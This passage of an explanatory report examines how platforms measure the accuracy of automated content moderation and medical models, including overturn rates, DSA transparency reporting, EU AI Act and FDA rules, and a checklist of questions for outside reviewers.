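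Monitoring has to continue after the last stage. In the four clinical systems that Kopanitsa followed, performance declined after validation, and the predicted probabilities often became inaccurate before the ranking of patients got worse. He analysed the first six months separately from the mature phase. Because he left out retrained systems, the study offers no evidence on how best to stage a release.

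### Why a falling overturn rate proves little

The number of overturned removals depends on how many removals are wrong, how many authors appeal and how often reviewers side with them. Only the first measures the model's performance, but managers like to judge a release by the overturn rate because it is easy to calculate.

Suppose the example platform tells its reviewers to overturn a removal only when they are certain. They now overturn 60% of the wrong removals they see instead of 80%, and 5% of the correct ones instead of 10%. The model and the appeals are the same as before, but reversals fall from 2,308 to 1,614 (30%) because appeals are harder to win. The longer form described earlier halves reversals by making appeals harder to file, without changing the share of appeals that succeed.

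A team can separate the possible causes of a fall in reversals by reporting appeals per removal and reversals per appeal, with the counts for each, and the date of each change to the appeal form or the reviewers' instructions. A blind re-review shows whether the reviewers' error rates have changed. Agarwal and colleagues write that a falling reversal count "requires explanation and is never by itself an improvement", and they apply the same rule to a fall in confirmed reports of missed violations.

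### Accuracy under the Digital Services Act

According to the European Commission, online services in the EU have had to report on their moderation at least once a year since 17 February 2024. Article 15 of the Digital Services Act requires them to include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated systems. Very large platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must report every six months and break the indicators down by official language. Most small firms are exempt.

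The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets a common reporting template that applies from 1 July 2025. The largest platforms first used it for the second half of 2025, with reports due by the end of February 2026. For other services, the first full year it covers is 2026. The template requires accuracy, precision and recall for each type of automated system, a description of the method, and the numbers of complaints after which the service upheld or reversed its decision. Where possible, services should also describe how accuracy varies between groups, such as demographic categories.

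The template doesn't specify how a service should decide whether a removal was correct. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, had already noted that the law specifies neither the data nor the standard of truth. They argued that "accuracy" should be interpreted as precision and recall, and showed in a simulation that a platform could estimate recall efficiently by using a trained classifier to divide posts into groups and sampling from each.

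Agarwal and colleagues identify three approaches that the text allows. A platform can re-judge a sample of its decisions, describe accuracy only qualitatively, or count the decisions that complaints didn't overturn. The last takes little extra work, and at least one platform has used it. TikTok's *DSA Transparency report* for September 2023 defined accuracy as the share of appealed videos and ads that TikTok didn't reinstate, which was about 94%. The report for October to December 2023 instead counted decisions that were "upheld or maintained" and gave 98.6%. If "maintained" includes removals that nobody appealed, much of the rise could come from the larger denominator. The table applies both readings to the example platform.

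| Measure | Now | Reviewers become stricter | A longer form halves appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appealed removals not overturned | 66.9% | 76.9% | 66.9% |
| All removals not overturned | 97.7% | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| Precision according to expert audits | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Agarwal and colleagues argue that complaint outcomes can't disprove an accuracy figure calculated from them. A platform that claimed 97.7% accuracy on this basis would necessarily find that 2.3% of its removals were overturned, so the match would be no evidence of accuracy. Granting fewer complaints would raise the figure without correcting any decision. Enough genuine reversals could, however, prove an audited figure wrong.

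Agarwal and colleagues also point out that the law requires platforms to disclose results but not to commit to a target, so a platform that sets no target can't miss one. They propose that platforms publish a target for precision and recall before the period starts, set independently of complaints. To discourage easy targets, they would require platforms to publish the targets they use internally and explain every revision. They also expect a lax target to be noticeable, because reversals would rarely, if ever, exceed it. A platform could still redefine which posts the target covers, so it would have to commit to that definition when it publishes the target.

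The first harmonised reports show how little the word "accuracy" conveys by itself. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures that eight platforms reported, including these:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
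| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Facebook can report 100% accuracy while missing almost half of the violations because most posts break no rule. Suppose 1,000 of a million posts violate the policy, and a model with Facebook's precision and recall removes 520 of them and 22 harmless posts. It makes 502 mistakes in a million decisions, so its accuracy is 99.95%, which rounds to 100%. YouTube's recall would mean that its automated systems catch about one violation in 670. That may come from how YouTube counted, and a fair comparison with TikTok's figure requires reading both methods.

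Several platforms also failed to follow the template. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported the figures by country instead of language, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages. A model that works badly in one small language could therefore go unnoticed.

According to DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, an independent group commissioned by Facebook called on the company in 2019 to publish precision and recall for human and automated decisions. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* publishes its "enforcement precision". It also describes mistakes as less than 0.1% of all content, which makes them look rarer than they would as a share of removals. If 1% of content were removed and 0.1% were removed wrongly, one removal in ten would be a mistake.

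### Rules for high-risk and medical models

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they reach the market or enter use. Developers must remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence a system's later inputs, and must address any such loop with suitable measures. The wording clearly covers a system that updates itself, but it is less clear whether it covers a model that its developer retrains every quarter and releases as a new version.

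Credit scoring and many medical devices count as high-risk. Content moderation isn't on the Act's list, and the entry for credit scoring excludes financial fraud detection, so the moderation and card-fraud models discussed here would usually fall outside Article 15(4). The high-risk duties don't apply yet, because an amending law in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

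In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration lets the maker of a medical device seek approval for future updates in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Congress authorised these plans in 2022, and the agency first issued final guidance on them for AI software in December 2024. The guidance recommends three parts:

- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update
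- an assessment of the benefits and risks

Once the agency has authorised the plan with the device, the company can release updates that follow it without a new submission for each one. A company retraining a treatment recommender on overrides could use the protocol to specify which kinds of override it will train on, how it will keep test patients separate, what score the new version must reach and when it will return to the old one. The plan doesn't correct bad labels, so the protection the agency provides depends on how well the company specifies these steps. The scheme doesn't cover clinical software that isn't legally a medical device.

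### Questions for an outside reviewer

An outside reviewer depends on the operator's records, and the operator also chooses the audit size, the groups and the standard for granting appeals. Agarwal and colleagues want someone outside the organisation to make these choices in advance, because a smaller audit is less likely to find a problem.

The reviewer should ask for counts that she can check against a second source. Trujillo and colleagues compared the platforms' reports with the EU's public database of moderation decisions for the same six months. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on user content on its own initiative under its terms, but the database held 0.17 million. Changes between reports matter too. *From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) found that total removals in four successive Instagram reports fell by 51%, then 67%, then 44%, with no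 explanation. A dated log of model and policy versions could show whether the model, the rules or the counting had changed.

Exclusion rules can change a headline figure just as much. For example, counting default decisions as reversals would inflate Appeals Centre Europe's overturn rate.

| Question | Evidence to ask for | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the test cases come from? | The sampling rule, the dates, and whether labellers saw a model's answer | Appeals or overrides supplied the cases |
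| Which records did the team exclude from training? | Counts for each reason, including new evidence, defaults, goodwill restores and unanswered appeals | One "overturned" code covers everything, or exclusions jump after an update |
| How often are reviewers wrong? | Blind re-review of upheld and overturned cases, by language and policy | The team rechecked only granted appeals, or assumed an error rate |
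| Who appeals? | Removals, removals open to appeal, appeals and reversals for each group | Percentages without counts, or silence treated as agreement |
| How many uncontested cases did experts audit? | Sample size, errors found and margin of error for each group | The audit shrinks, or "no errors found" rests on a few dozen cases |
| What has the model stopped doing? | Actions that only the old model takes, by type and group, with expert judgements on a sample | Complaints and actions fall together, and nobody has checked the missing actions |
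| Which model and policy made each decision? | Versions at the decision and at the review, with thresholds and release dates | Figures jump on a date with no matching entry in the log |
| What does "accuracy" mean? | The formula, the denominator and the source of the correct answers | The figure comes from complaint outcomes |
| When did the team set the pass mark? | A dated document and the results of rejected candidates | The target first appears alongside the results |
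| Can the team go back? | The date of the last successful trial of the old model, and a list of the new model's decisions | Nobody can identify the cases that the new model decided |
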